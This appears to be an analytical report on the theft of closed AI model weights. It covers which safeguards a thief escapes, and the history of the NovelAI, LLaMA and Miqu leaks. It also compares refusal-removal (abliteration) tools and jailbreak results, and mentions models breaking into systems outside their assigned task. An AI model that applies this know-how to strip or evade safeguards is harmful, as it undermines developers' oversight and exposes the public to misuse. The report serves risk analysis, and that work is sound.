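Refusal-removal methods work only on refusals trained into the weights. A closed model's developer also runs filters, account checks and monitoring, which are separate from the weights. A thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids these safeguards without needing a tool to remove them.

### The systems around the model

Classifiers are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that recognise dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its leading public model that September, describes how classifiers block help with hacking. While Fable processes a conversation, a probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine which ones are blocked.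 When this happens, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

The probe reads Fable's internal activity, so it would probably be useless with a different model. But it does not change Fable's weights, so a thief who had also stolen Anthropic's serving software could leave the probe out.

Developers also check who their users are and can ban accounts for misuse, but a thief has no account to ban. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes identity checks for people who want more help with security work, and says the company may limit access to its most permissive models where it can't see how customers use them. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, after finding uses that could support biological weapons development.

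Some of these systems restrain the model rather than the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around Codex, its coding product, could reduce how often a model broke into systems outside its assigned task. The rate fell to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses in research. If a thief ran the model without similar instructions and software, it might overstep more often, which could draw attention to the theft.

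Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as possibly able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic lists the protections it applies for that reason:

- real-time classifiers
- controls on who can be exempt from the classifiers
- a bug bounty programme and threat intelligence
- fast responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying
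- security against theft of the weights

All but the last mainly protect the service. If the last one fails, the thief's copy runs without the others.

People can sometimes get past the outer safeguards without stealing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological requests. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it could not have cut off access to a stolen copy.

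### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos is limited to vetted people and organisations. Mythos has looser safeguards for biology, and will have looser ones for cybersecurity once Anthropic extends its verification programme.

Anthropic had already done this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Opus 4.8. Nachez writes in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes the restrictions as a layer that is separate from the weights and applied when the model runs.

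The classifiers greatly limit what users can do. They intervened so consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Two outside firms sent Fable more than 13,000 prompts in total, and neither got a working attack from Fable alone. But with the safeguards off, the same weights produced working exploits in 245 out of 250 attempts on a test built from known flaws in an old version of Firefox. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the figure overstates the danger to real users, but it still shows that little of Fable's resistance is in the weights. In cybersecurity, someone who stole Fable 5.1 would in effect have Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off.

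### What the weights still refuse

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 still refused many requests, although the company writes at one point that the model "has no safeguards". Without a system prompt or any of the production classifiers, it gave a harmless response to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website raised the figure to 99.53%, which cut harmful responses about elevenfold, but a thief would have no reason to use that prompt. Anthropic graded the answers strictly, and many of the responses it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

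A thief would therefore run into trained refusals on most openly harmful requests, but these refusals work much better on some subjects than others. In the Firefox test, Anthropic used the finished model with its trained refusals in place, and they barely hindered the work. Security researchers write exploits as part of their job, so it is hard to train a model to refuse such work without making it useless to defenders.

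Anthropic found that the model's trained refusals tended to lower its scores in biology, both when experts tried to get dangerous help from it and in some automated tests. For several of these results, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the harmlessness training.

A thief who wanted help with hacking might therefore need little or no refusal removal. The model refused openly malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but it helped with work that could serve either attackers or defenders, so a thief could often describe an attack as a security test. A thief who wanted help with a biological weapon would be much more likely to need refusal removal.

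Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 suggests that the outer layer of safeguards can also be the stricter one for defenders. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse the records of an attack on the company. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, guardrails on commercial models blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines, and it completed the analysis. Some of the blocks may have come from the closed models' own refusals, and GLM may simply refuse less, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the outer layer.

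A thief could also use jailbreaks to get past the refusals trained into the weights. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, without changing its weights. A developer that hosts its own model can notice such attempts, ban the account and train the model or its classifiers to resist them. A thief can try as many prompts as the hardware allows, and a jailbreak that works on the stolen copy will keep working. But a jailbreak may not work on every request, so a thief who planned to use the model heavily would probably still prefer to remove the refusals.

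### Versions with fewer refusals

Developers keep versions that refuse less, partly because refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do. Anthropic has some "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards. It used one in its biology tests and another to play the attacker in automated tests of Fable's defences. Outside evaluators may also test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. In a post about its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic mentions requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. They don't need the weights for this, because Anthropic can give them access through its own service.

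The helpful-only version used in the biology tests was an earlier snapshot that Anthropic considered representative of the finished model. A thief who took that snapshot instead of the finished model would probably get a model nearly as capable and avoid most of the work of removing refusals.

OpenAI also tests models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI (2026) wrote that in tests it ran in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and that it ran the tests without its production classifiers. It had therefore weakened the safeguards both in the models and in the systems around them.

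OpenAI does not explain in the statement how it reduced the refusals. It might have trained separate versions or given the ordinary ones instructions that made them more willing to comply. Only separate training would have built the reduction into the weights. In its later technical report, OpenAI writes that research work often runs without production safeguards, "such as safety classifiers and model training". This suggests that some research versions lack part of the safety training, but it does not show which ones or how much they lack.

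GPT-5.4-Cyber more clearly has different weights from GPT-5.4. OpenAI fine-tuned it from that model to refuse less security work and to add some abilities, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. It offered this version to vetted security companies and researchers in April 2026. A thief who took GPT-5.4-Cyber would face fewer refusals about hacking than one who took GPT-5.4, whereas it would make no difference whether a thief took Fable or Mythos.

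GPT-5.4-Cyber also provides some evidence about what happens when someone who holds a closed model's weights fine-tunes it. OpenAI lowered the refusals for one subject and still considered the model good enough for professionals. But it published no refusal rates with the announcement. It also had its own training data, software and staff, so a thief might get a worse result.

A base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant, would have the fewest refusals to remove. It might still decline occasionally, because text from the internet includes many refusals by other AI models. But a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. OpenAI notes that later training shapes much of a model's behaviour. This later training also teaches recent models to use tools and work through long tasks. A thief with only a base model would have to do that training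 themselves, which is a much larger job than removing refusals.

| Version a thief might take | Refusals in the weights | Work left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Public release, such as Fable 5.1 | Most openly harmful requests | Remove the refusals or find jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuned to refuse less on one subject, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer on that subject, probably the usual ones elsewhere | Remove refusals on other subjects, if the thief needs them |
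| Helpful-only | Occasional | Little or none |
| Base model | Few | Train it to follow instructions and use tools |

A thief may not be able to choose which version of the model to steal. Copies of the public version have to be on the machines that serve customers, while other versions are more likely to be in research storage. Someone who broke into only one of these places could take only the versions kept there.

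### How far results from open models apply

Outsiders can't test abliteration on a closed model because it requires the weights. Its success on Llama or Gemma is only moderate evidence that it would work on Claude or GPT.

A closed model's refusals could be weaker than an open model's, because its developer can rely on classifiers for the most dangerous subjects, as Anthropic largely does with hacking. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Anthropic's other recent models, whose rates were between 96.3% and 97.1%. This is consistent with closed developers relying less on trained refusals, but the gap is small, and most of the difference from Opus 5, the previous release, came from questions about illegal drugs.

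A thief might not get rid of every refusal. Anthropic's helpful-only version, which lacks the safeguards, still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous or dual-use biology tasks, so an edited copy of the finished model probably would too. Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions about the model's abilities, so it probably wouldn't matter much to a thief either.

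The evidence for fine-tuning is somewhat better than for abliteration, because outsiders can try it on a closed model if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked through such a service, but that model is much older than current ones. A thief who found that abliteration failed could try fine-tuning instead.

Refusal removal therefore matters only for refusals trained into the weights, and mainly when the thief has a public version and wants help that the model openly refuses. For such a thief, removing refusals could determine whether the model is useful for that purpose. It doesn't affect classifiers, account checks or monitoring, which make up most of the difference between Fable and Mythos in cybersecurity.

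## Whether leaked models have drawn community work

People were openly using and adapting three leaked models within days of each leak: a NovelAI image model in October 2022, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and a Mistral model known as Miqu in January 2024. This is some evidence against the second view, which assumes that most people would avoid working on a leaked model, mainly for legal reasons. But some of the work often credited to the LLaMA leak came from people who had Meta's permission, and there is much less evidence about what people built from Miqu.

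### NovelAI's image model, October 2022

NovelAI, run by the American company Anlatan, is a subscription service for writing stories and generating images. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, and the weights were circulating online about a week later. Analytics India Magazine's *When Stability AI Went Rogue On Reddit Rampage* reports that a user of the anonymous message board 4chan extracted the model through an exploit on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Some of NovelAI's source code also leaked, according to *新闻* ("News"), a page on the Chinese community site novelai.dev. Of the three leaks, this is the only one in which an outsider broke in and took a model its owner had never shared.

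The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI had released openly that August, so people already had software that could run most of it. NovelAI has described its main changes:

- Stable Diffusion uses a separate network, called a text encoder, to turn the user's prompt into numbers. NovelAI took those numbers from the encoder's second-to-last layer instead of its last.
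- It tripled the maximum prompt length, from 75 tokens to 225, by running the encoder on pieces of the prompt and joining the results.
- It added hypernetworks, small optional networks that adjust how the image model responds to the prompt, for example to produce a particular style.
- It trained on images of many shapes instead of cropping them all to squares. This required new training code but nothing new to run the finished model.

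The first two changes affect only how a program prepares the prompt. NovelAI had found that the original Stable Diffusion's images still matched the prompt, though slightly less accurately, when it used the other layer. So a program that used the wrong layer with the leaked model would probably have drawn worse images, but not nonsense.

Hypernetworks needed new code, which AUTOMATIC1111, the developer of the most popular free interface for Stable Diffusion, added soon after the leak. This made the interface compatible with the leaked files. By 11 October, users could train their own hypernetworks, and a new option brought the interface's images closer to those from NovelAI's paid service. In November, users worked out what two of the service's features, Enhance and Variation, did to an image. Volunteers therefore copied parts of the service as well as running the model.

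People also built new models from the leaked one. Kev's *The Best Stable Diffusion Anime Models (Comparison)* describes Anything V3, a very popular model for anime-style images, as a fine-tuned version of it. The OrangeMix series, popular in Japan, usually merged Anything V3 with the leaked model and others. Kev adds that most of the popular anime models of the time descended from NovelAI's in some way. The leaked model probably attracted people mainly because NovelAI had trained it on millions of anime images, while the leading free alternative, Waifu Diffusion, had been trained on 300,000.

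Kev writes for a hobby site and gives no evidence for these lineages, and some people dispute them. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user claimed that Anything V3 infringed Anlatan's copyright and that its publisher had confessed. Others dismissed this as spam. The accuser quoted two complaints that Anlatan had sent to Google, but both concern people distributing NovelAI's own files, and neither mentions Anything V3. A user named ryuuusyutumodelleaked made a similar complaint about OrangeMix in *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, and the model's publisher closed the discussion. Kev's account is plausible, but merging makes a model's ancestry hard to prove, which also makes it hard for an owner to get the descendants taken down.

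After AUTOMATIC1111 supported the leaked model, NovelAI's team accused him of stealing its code. He replied that he had written his own version from earlier open research, that the function in question had been public since December 2021, and that NovelAI had used his code. Analytics India Magazine sided with him on the timing. When he refused to remove hypernetwork support, the administrators of the Stable Diffusion community on Discord, a chat service, banned him. Stability AI also took over the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit and removed a link to his project, though it soon promised to return the forum to its moderators. The project continued, and Kev's guide still recommends his interface for running anime models.

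Anlatan acted against the leaked files themselves. In complaints dated 12 November 2022, it objected to Google about notebooks (documents that run code on Google's computers) that distributed the weights. Anlatan (2022) also asked GitHub to take down a repository and more than 20 copies of it, which contained some of Anlatan's server code and links to the leaked software. It wrote that it had caught the same user before. GitHub first gave the owners of at least some of these repositories a chance to make changes.

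Some of the copies disappeared well before that. By 19 October, links to the model were going dead, and novelai.dev was asking readers to host backups. A few days later, someone reported that a Chinese company, apparently Baidu, seemed to be blocking the files. But Kev's guide, updated in or after July 2023, still had download instructions for the leaked model and links to Anything V3 and OrangeMix. The takedowns had made the leaked model less convenient to get, but the models said to descend from it were as easy to download as any other.

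### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March somebody posted them on 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of the files with each other. Vice, quoted in Fortune (2023), described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

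The person who leaked Meta's model was probably an approved recipient. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found a personal download link from Meta among the leaked files. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, an engineer found that the leaked weights matched the official ones.

Meta had published code for running LLaMA, so nobody had to work out the architecture. Even so, for several days many people on Twitter thought the model was bad. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code. He changed how the program chose each token and made repetition less likely. The output then seemed to him close to GPT-3's, and he published his changes. This is one enthusiast's impression, but a thief working alone could easily make the same mistake of judging the model by output produced with poor settings, and would have nobody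 to correct it.

The leak is also part of the early history of llama.cpp. Gerganov (2023) published a first version of *llama.cpp* on 10 March, a week after the torrent appeared. He wanted to run LLaMA on a MacBook at four bits per weight. He wrote that he had "hacked" the program together "in an evening" and had no idea whether it worked correctly. This version could run only the smallest LLaMA model, and the text usually got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens. But it shrank that model from about 14 gigabytes to 4, and in his example it produced about 18 tokens per second on a laptop.

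The next day, Willison (2023) reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that the program worked on his laptop. He had long hoped to run a GPT-3-class model at home. In 2026, when Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face, Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's influence on the use of AI models on personal computers.

This general tool didn't exist before LLaMA leaked, so the first view is not quite right about the order of events. Gerganov wrote it for LLaMA, and other people later extended it to hundreds of models. But llama.cpp contained no weights, and Gerganov told users to obtain the originals without saying how they should do so or where he had got his own copy. He could have written the program with or without Meta's permission, though far fewer people could have used it in March 2023 if the weights had not leaked.

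The same uncertainty applies to much of the other early work on LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several projects from the first weeks. One user ran the largest model on a single data-centre chip, but the article does not give the source of that copy. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the 13-billion-weight model into a chatbot, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega was a 4chan user, but he said he had downloaded the weights legitimately.

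Stanford researchers made the most influential early derivative, Alpaca, by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. They presumably had permission to use LLaMA, but they still withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. The second view predicts this kind of caution, and here it came from the sort of people whose work on a released model would be especially useful.

Some uses did come from the leak. In a 2023 letter, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley mention people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They cite a Vice article whose headline refers to the "leaked" model. Presser also experimented with weights he had obtained without Meta's approval.

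Presser told people about a download link he had found, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He says it took him another 90 minutes to put a copy on a hosting service with free downloads, and that thousands of people probably used it. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) about Presser's download program. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, meaning the original and its copies. Copying a repository takes one click, so the number is better evidence of interest than of work.

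The response at Hugging Face was slower and more public. Its chief executive said that Meta was sending takedown requests, Al-Sibai reports in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero posted one of these requests on the page of a program that used LLaMA. osanseviero wrote that Hugging Face was investigating and asked Meta and the program's owner to respond in public if possible. The post linked to a similar discussion on another LLaMA page, which a user later found was gone.

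LLaMA remained available despite the takedowns. Three months after the leak, the senators still described its availability as "unrestrained". They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread and asked what the company had done to track its use. Meta told reporters that it would continue its open research practices, and in July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. After that, most people had little reason to use the leaked version. A commenter on Hugging Face later claimed that Llama 2 would not have existed without the leak, but gave no evidence.

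### Mistral's Miqu, January 2024

On 28 January 2024 a user named Miqu Dev posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. Its instructions used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French company that had released several open models. Some users guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked an old model. According to VentureBeat, he added that the copy was quantized and watermarked, and that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly".

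Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, which every major open tool already supported, so users could test the leaked model immediately without first adapting their tools. The Decoder reports that the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of these early tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher.

A user called 152334H soon published an unquantized copy. Only the quantized files are known to have leaked, so this was presumably a conversion back to a higher-precision format. Such a conversion can't restore the detail lost to rounding, but it makes the model easier to fine-tune and merge with ordinary tools. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, called the copy good and expected fine-tuned versions that would beat GPT-4 "pretty soon". Both news articles date from the first week, too early to tell whether he was right. They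 are good evidence that the leaked model ran well and that people wanted to work on it, but they give little information about how much work followed.

Mistral seems not to have tried to remove the files. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the model was still there when VentureBeat reported his confirmation. Users debated removal in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page. One person asked for the model to come down unless its poster explained where it came from, citing respect for Mistral and the risk of discouraging other companies from sharing models. Most replies opposed removal. Some users promised to upload the model again or share it by torrent, and one urged Hugging Face's staff to ask Mistral before deleting anything.

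The model still had no licence, so a company that built a product on it would have taken a legal risk. Businesses had little reason to do so, because Mixtral was nearly as good and free to use. Hobbyists were much less constrained by the lack of a licence.

### The three leaks compared

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the weights got out** | An outsider extracted them | Probably through an approved researcher | Through a customer's employee |
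| **Approximate size** | 1 billion weights | 7 to 65 billion | 70 billion |
| **Fit with existing tools** | Good after small additions | Ran on Meta's published code | Already supported, as a version of Llama 2 |
| **What people built** | Compatible interface; fine-tunes and merges, some of disputed origin | Chatbots and laptop software, partly by authorised users | An unquantized copy; later work poorly documented |
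| **Owner's response** | Takedown notices to GitHub and Google | Takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face | No known attempt at removal |
| **What remained available** | The leaked model and its reputed descendants | Leaked copies, then the official Llama 2 | The original upload, at least for the first days |

People have worked openly on leaked models, so the second view is wrong if it means that they won't. The owners' notices removed particular copies, but people who wanted the weights could still get them. The strongest evidence against the second view is NovelAI's leaked model, which apparently became the main starting point for a whole style of image generation even though people could have built on Stable Diffusion legally.

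The second view could still be right that a leaked model attracts less work than a released one. Nobody seems to have counted the derivatives of these leaks in a way that can be compared with Qwen or Llama. Such a count would be difficult because ancestry is disputed, and people have a reason not to mention that a model came from a leak. The LLaMA leak doesn't settle the question either, because Meta released Llama 2 four months after it and much of the work moved to that model.

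In two of the cases, the owners could trace at least part of the leak. Presser thought that Meta could identify its leaker by matching the download link to its records. Mensch knew what kind of person had leaked Miqu, though he did not say whether he learned this from the watermark. If a company marks each customer's copy differently, the mark can identify the source of a leak as well as the model. That would deter employees and customers more than it would deter a foreign intelligence service.

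### Leaks and takedowns in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no publicly confirmed leak or theft of a large language model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Several similar-sounding incidents involved something else. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers people who reportedly reached the model by guessing where it was located, but there is no indication that they copied the weights. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026) describes Anthropic's accusation that firms used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities.

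The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any weights. A leak is public by definition, but a theft could go unnoticed if the thief kept the weights private, and a company that discovered the theft might not announce it.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that GitHub removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations at Anthropic's request. One programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed up.

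Someone could also rewrite leaked architecture code, giving the open tools a version that contained none of the original text. Weights can't be replaced this way, because a model's usefulness is in its particular numbers, and any useful copy still contains those numbers or something derived from them. This makes a plain copy of the weights easier to recognise than rewritten code, although fine-tuning and merging make the weights harder to recognise.

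People who modify released models have also faced legal pressure. By May 2026 a representative of Meta had sent a legal notice to the developers of Heretic, one of the abliteration tools that Young tested. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's own announcement, the developers removed all their modified Llama models, set up a copy of the project in Germany and started work on ways to distribute models without depending on any one website. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that Meta's exact claims were not public but probably concerned the Llama licence.

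If a single notice can make a project withdraw its versions of a model that Meta itself gave away, the owner of a stolen model could probably get versions of it withdrawn too. But the developers removed only their Llama models, and anyone could still use the tool on Llama at home.

Hugging Face has been less strict about modified models in general. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, and many remained. Most are presumably versions of released models, whose developers have seldom complained. Hugging Face would have stronger reasons to act if OpenAI or Anthropic reported a stolen model, particularly now that it is being bought by Nvidia, a large public company.

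### How far the three cases apply to a leading closed model

The most obvious difference is size. An ordinary graphics card could run NovelAI's model, and a good laptop could run the smaller versions of LLaMA. DeepSeek V4-Pro is about 23 times the size of Miqu, and leading closed models may be about as large as V4-Pro or larger.

A model that large would be harder to run than to distribute. Presser downloaded LLaMA at 220 megabytes per second. At that speed, a four-bit copy of a model like V4-Pro, about 0.8 terabytes, would take roughly an hour to download. Running it would require a server with eight data-centre chips. At $3 per chip per hour, renting the server would cost $24 per hour, or about $17,500 per month. A hobbyist could afford an afternoon of experiments, but not the months of casual use that produced many of the anime models.

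Most of the groups that own such servers are companies and universities, which have the most to lose from using stolen property. When a leaked model could run on a laptop, Stanford's caution hardly mattered, because plenty of individuals worked on the model anyway. For a trillion-weight model, similar caution by institutions could remove a large share of the people able to do the work. The second view is therefore more convincing for a very large leaked model than for those that have leaked so far, though less so if companies in some countries felt safe ignoring the owner's claims.

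Volunteers could also shrink the model. In March 2023 Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA, because most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. Within days, Gerganov had the smallest version running on a laptop. People would no doubt try to compress a leaked leading model, but getting it from a server to a laptop would be a much bigger step, and heavier compression would reduce the model's ability more.

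All three models also either resembled something that open tools already supported or came with published code. If a leaked model had an unfamiliar architecture, someone would have to port it before open tools could run it. Many people could work on this in public after a leak, so it would probably go faster than for a lone thief. The engine's main developers might refuse the code, as AUTOMATIC1111's critics wanted him to, but other people could publish it separately through vLLM's plugins or in copies of the open projects.

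There is no good example yet of a community removing refusals from a model whose owner had tried to keep it closed. LLaMA was a base model, and the senators complained that it would write a message to trick someone's parents out of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. NovelAI's model drew pictures, and neither early article about Miqu mentions anyone removing its refusals. But people have abliterated thousands of released models, so somebody would almost certainly try it on a leaked one.

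Finally, the owners did not try very hard to stop the sharing. Mistral seems to have done nothing, and Meta was moving toward open releases anyway. Anlatan had the most to lose, because its business depended on selling access, but it was a small company and relied on takedown notices. OpenAI or Anthropic would have far more money to spend on lawyers, and a government that considered the model dangerous might prosecute people for sharing it. Such enforcement would probably drive much of the work off the main websites, where other volunteers could most easily find it. It would be less likely to eliminate the copies, since even the mild enforcement against LLaMA led people to set up new ones within hours.

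## What a thief loses by working alone

A group that keeps a stolen model to itself can download every general tool, but it gets no help like that which volunteers gave to models that leaked. Some of that help would add little, because volunteers often repeat each other's work, and a small team can do some of the rest itself.

### How much of the work is repetition

Of the work people do on specific models, edited versions with refusals removed are the easiest to count. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The CBS News search mentioned earlier returned more than 8,000, so the total depends on when and how people count.

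Most of this growth probably comes from easier tools rather than more skilled people. Heretic automates the whole process and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now requires only a laptop costing about $400. This can be true only of small models, but when a job becomes that easy, many people will do it to the same model.

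Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* gives an idea of how much the listings repeat each other. It compares twelve edited versions of one Google model with 12 billion weights. The versions were chosen because they were popular or recent, and at least six came from Heretic or from training on its output. If a dozen versions per model were typical, 6,000 listings would cover only about 500 models.

The tester gave each version 400 harmful requests and used another AI model to judge the answers. The unedited model complied with 21% of the requests, mostly ones about copyright or misinformation. The edited versions complied with 24% to 90%. The lowest figure is misleading because that version's maker wanted to change only its answers on cybersecurity. The other edited versions complied with 46% to 90%.

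The damage to other abilities also varied, from none to a loss of 22 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Seven of the twelve versions lost two points or less. The version that lost 22 points complied with only about two-thirds of the harmful requests, so the greater damage did not bring unusually high compliance.

The median version complied with about 74% of the requests. Someone who picked the best of the twelve would therefore gain about 15 points over a typical version, but only after somebody had tested them all. These are one tester's results for one small model, and nobody seems to have checked them independently. They suggest that people who download a popular model benefit from having several attempts to choose from, even when many use the same tool.

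### Other people's versions against one researcher's

Young's November 2026 study comes closest to directly testing whether many people do better than one. He edited ten models himself, and for five of them he also tested versions that other people had posted on Hugging Face, eight in all. Four of the eight refused fewer harmful prompts than his best version of the same model. One posted version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for his best, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. The other four did no better than his.

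Averages calculated from his figures put these differences in proportion:

| Edited versions of the five models | Harmful prompts refused, on average |
|---|---|
| All 20 of Young's versions, four for each model | 35% |
| The best of his four for each model | 6.7% |
| The eight versions posted by other people | 6.4% |

The last two averages are not perfectly comparable, because some of the models had more than one posted version, but they still suggest that trying several methods matters much more than having several people try them. Someone who picked one of Young's four methods at random would have got a model that refused about a third of the prompts. Young used all four, kept the best result, and did about as well on average as the people who posted their own versions. He chose his best versions after seeing the test results, which makes them look slightly better than they are, but the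 other people presumably didn't post their failures either.

The four posted versions that beat Young's also changed the models more. He measured this by how much less likely each edited model was to give the original's answers to harmless prompts, with zero meaning no change. The four versions scored 0.085 to 0.151, and his best versions scored 0.042 to 0.060. The extra change did little visible harm, since average scores on five ability tests moved by no more than a point.

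Young's limits on each search also held his versions back, and he calls the remaining refusals "an upper bound, not a floor". A thief working alone could relax those limits, so some of the posted versions' advantage doesn't depend on having many people work on them.

Another part of the advantage may be luck. Somebody had posted a version of Qwen3.8 made with ARA and the same default settings that Young used. It refused 26.4% of the prompts, while Young's refused 40.4%. Different people get different results from the same program, and everyone else can download the best one. A thief can run the program several times but can't download somebody else's lucky result, which is more useful than knowing the method that produced it.

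Releasing a model publicly does not guarantee that anyone will remove its refusals. Young found no edited version of OLMo 2 32B by anyone else, although the weights had been public since March 2025. The best of his own versions refused 3.6% of the prompts. He was in much the same position for refusal removal as a thief with a private model, and his result was comparable to those for more popular models.

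The work was also cheap. At the search times given earlier, trying all four methods on one of Young's larger models would take a little over two hours on one chip. Even if it took ten times as long on a stolen model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro, renting an eight-chip server at $24 an hour would cost about $540. That estimate excludes testing and the engineer's time, and assumes that the tools already support the model and that a mixture-of-experts model is no harder to edit.

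His results also show that the last few refusals may matter little. On Qwen3.8, the refusal rates of 14.0% and 1.4% differ tenfold, but they mean that the model did not refuse 86% and 98.6% of prompts. Most users could get past the remaining refusals by rewording the request or trying again. The gap would matter more if the remaining refusals were concentrated in the one subject the thief cared about.

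### Tool updates still reach a thief

A thief who works alone still benefits from improvements made to the general tools after the theft. The developers publish updates for everyone, and downloading one reveals nothing about the model it will be used on.

Heretic's developer added ARA, for example, in version 2.0, released in 2026. Gemma 4 31B still refused 40.4% of harmful prompts after the best older method Young tried, but only 0.6% after ARA. Someone with a private model that behaved like Gemma 4 could have struggled with the older methods for months, then removed most of the remaining refusals by installing an update. That drop of about 40 percentage points is larger than any gap Young reported between a posted version and his own best.

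Updates to Heretic do not depend on the websites that host models edited with it. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available even if sites like Hugging Face removed those models.

Inference engines improve in the same way, though a thief benefits only from changes to parts that the stolen model shares with public ones. If the stolen model had the same design as DeepSeek V4, the thief would get nearly all of the fivefold speed gain described earlier. If its attention worked differently, the thief would get only the more general improvements, such as better handling of queued requests. A major update could also break a plugin that the thief had written for an unusual architecture, and the thief might then have to repair it or stay on an old version without the improvements.

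### What only work on the same model provides

Some methods need a component prepared separately for each model. One of them, J-space ablation, finds the refusal direction using a "lens" fitted to the model. Young tested it on only two of his ten models because suitable lenses existed only for those two. A thief could download the technique but would have to fit the lens. The loss would be small in this case, because J-space ablation removed little refusal.

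Finding faults is probably a more serious loss. The comparison of Gemma versions includes a few that their users could easily have missed:

- One edited version's score on school maths problems fell by 15 points, which looked like damage to its mathematical ability. In fact it had failed to finish 24% of the problems, because it kept reasoning until it ran out of space. On the problems it did finish, its score was within a point of the original's.
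- Two versions consisted of a small adapter that the maker had also merged into the full weights. Rounding during the merge erased the edit, so anyone who used the merged files would have had a nearly unedited model.
- A count of typical refusal phrases misjudged one version's compliance by 13 points, compared with the AI judge that read the whole answer.

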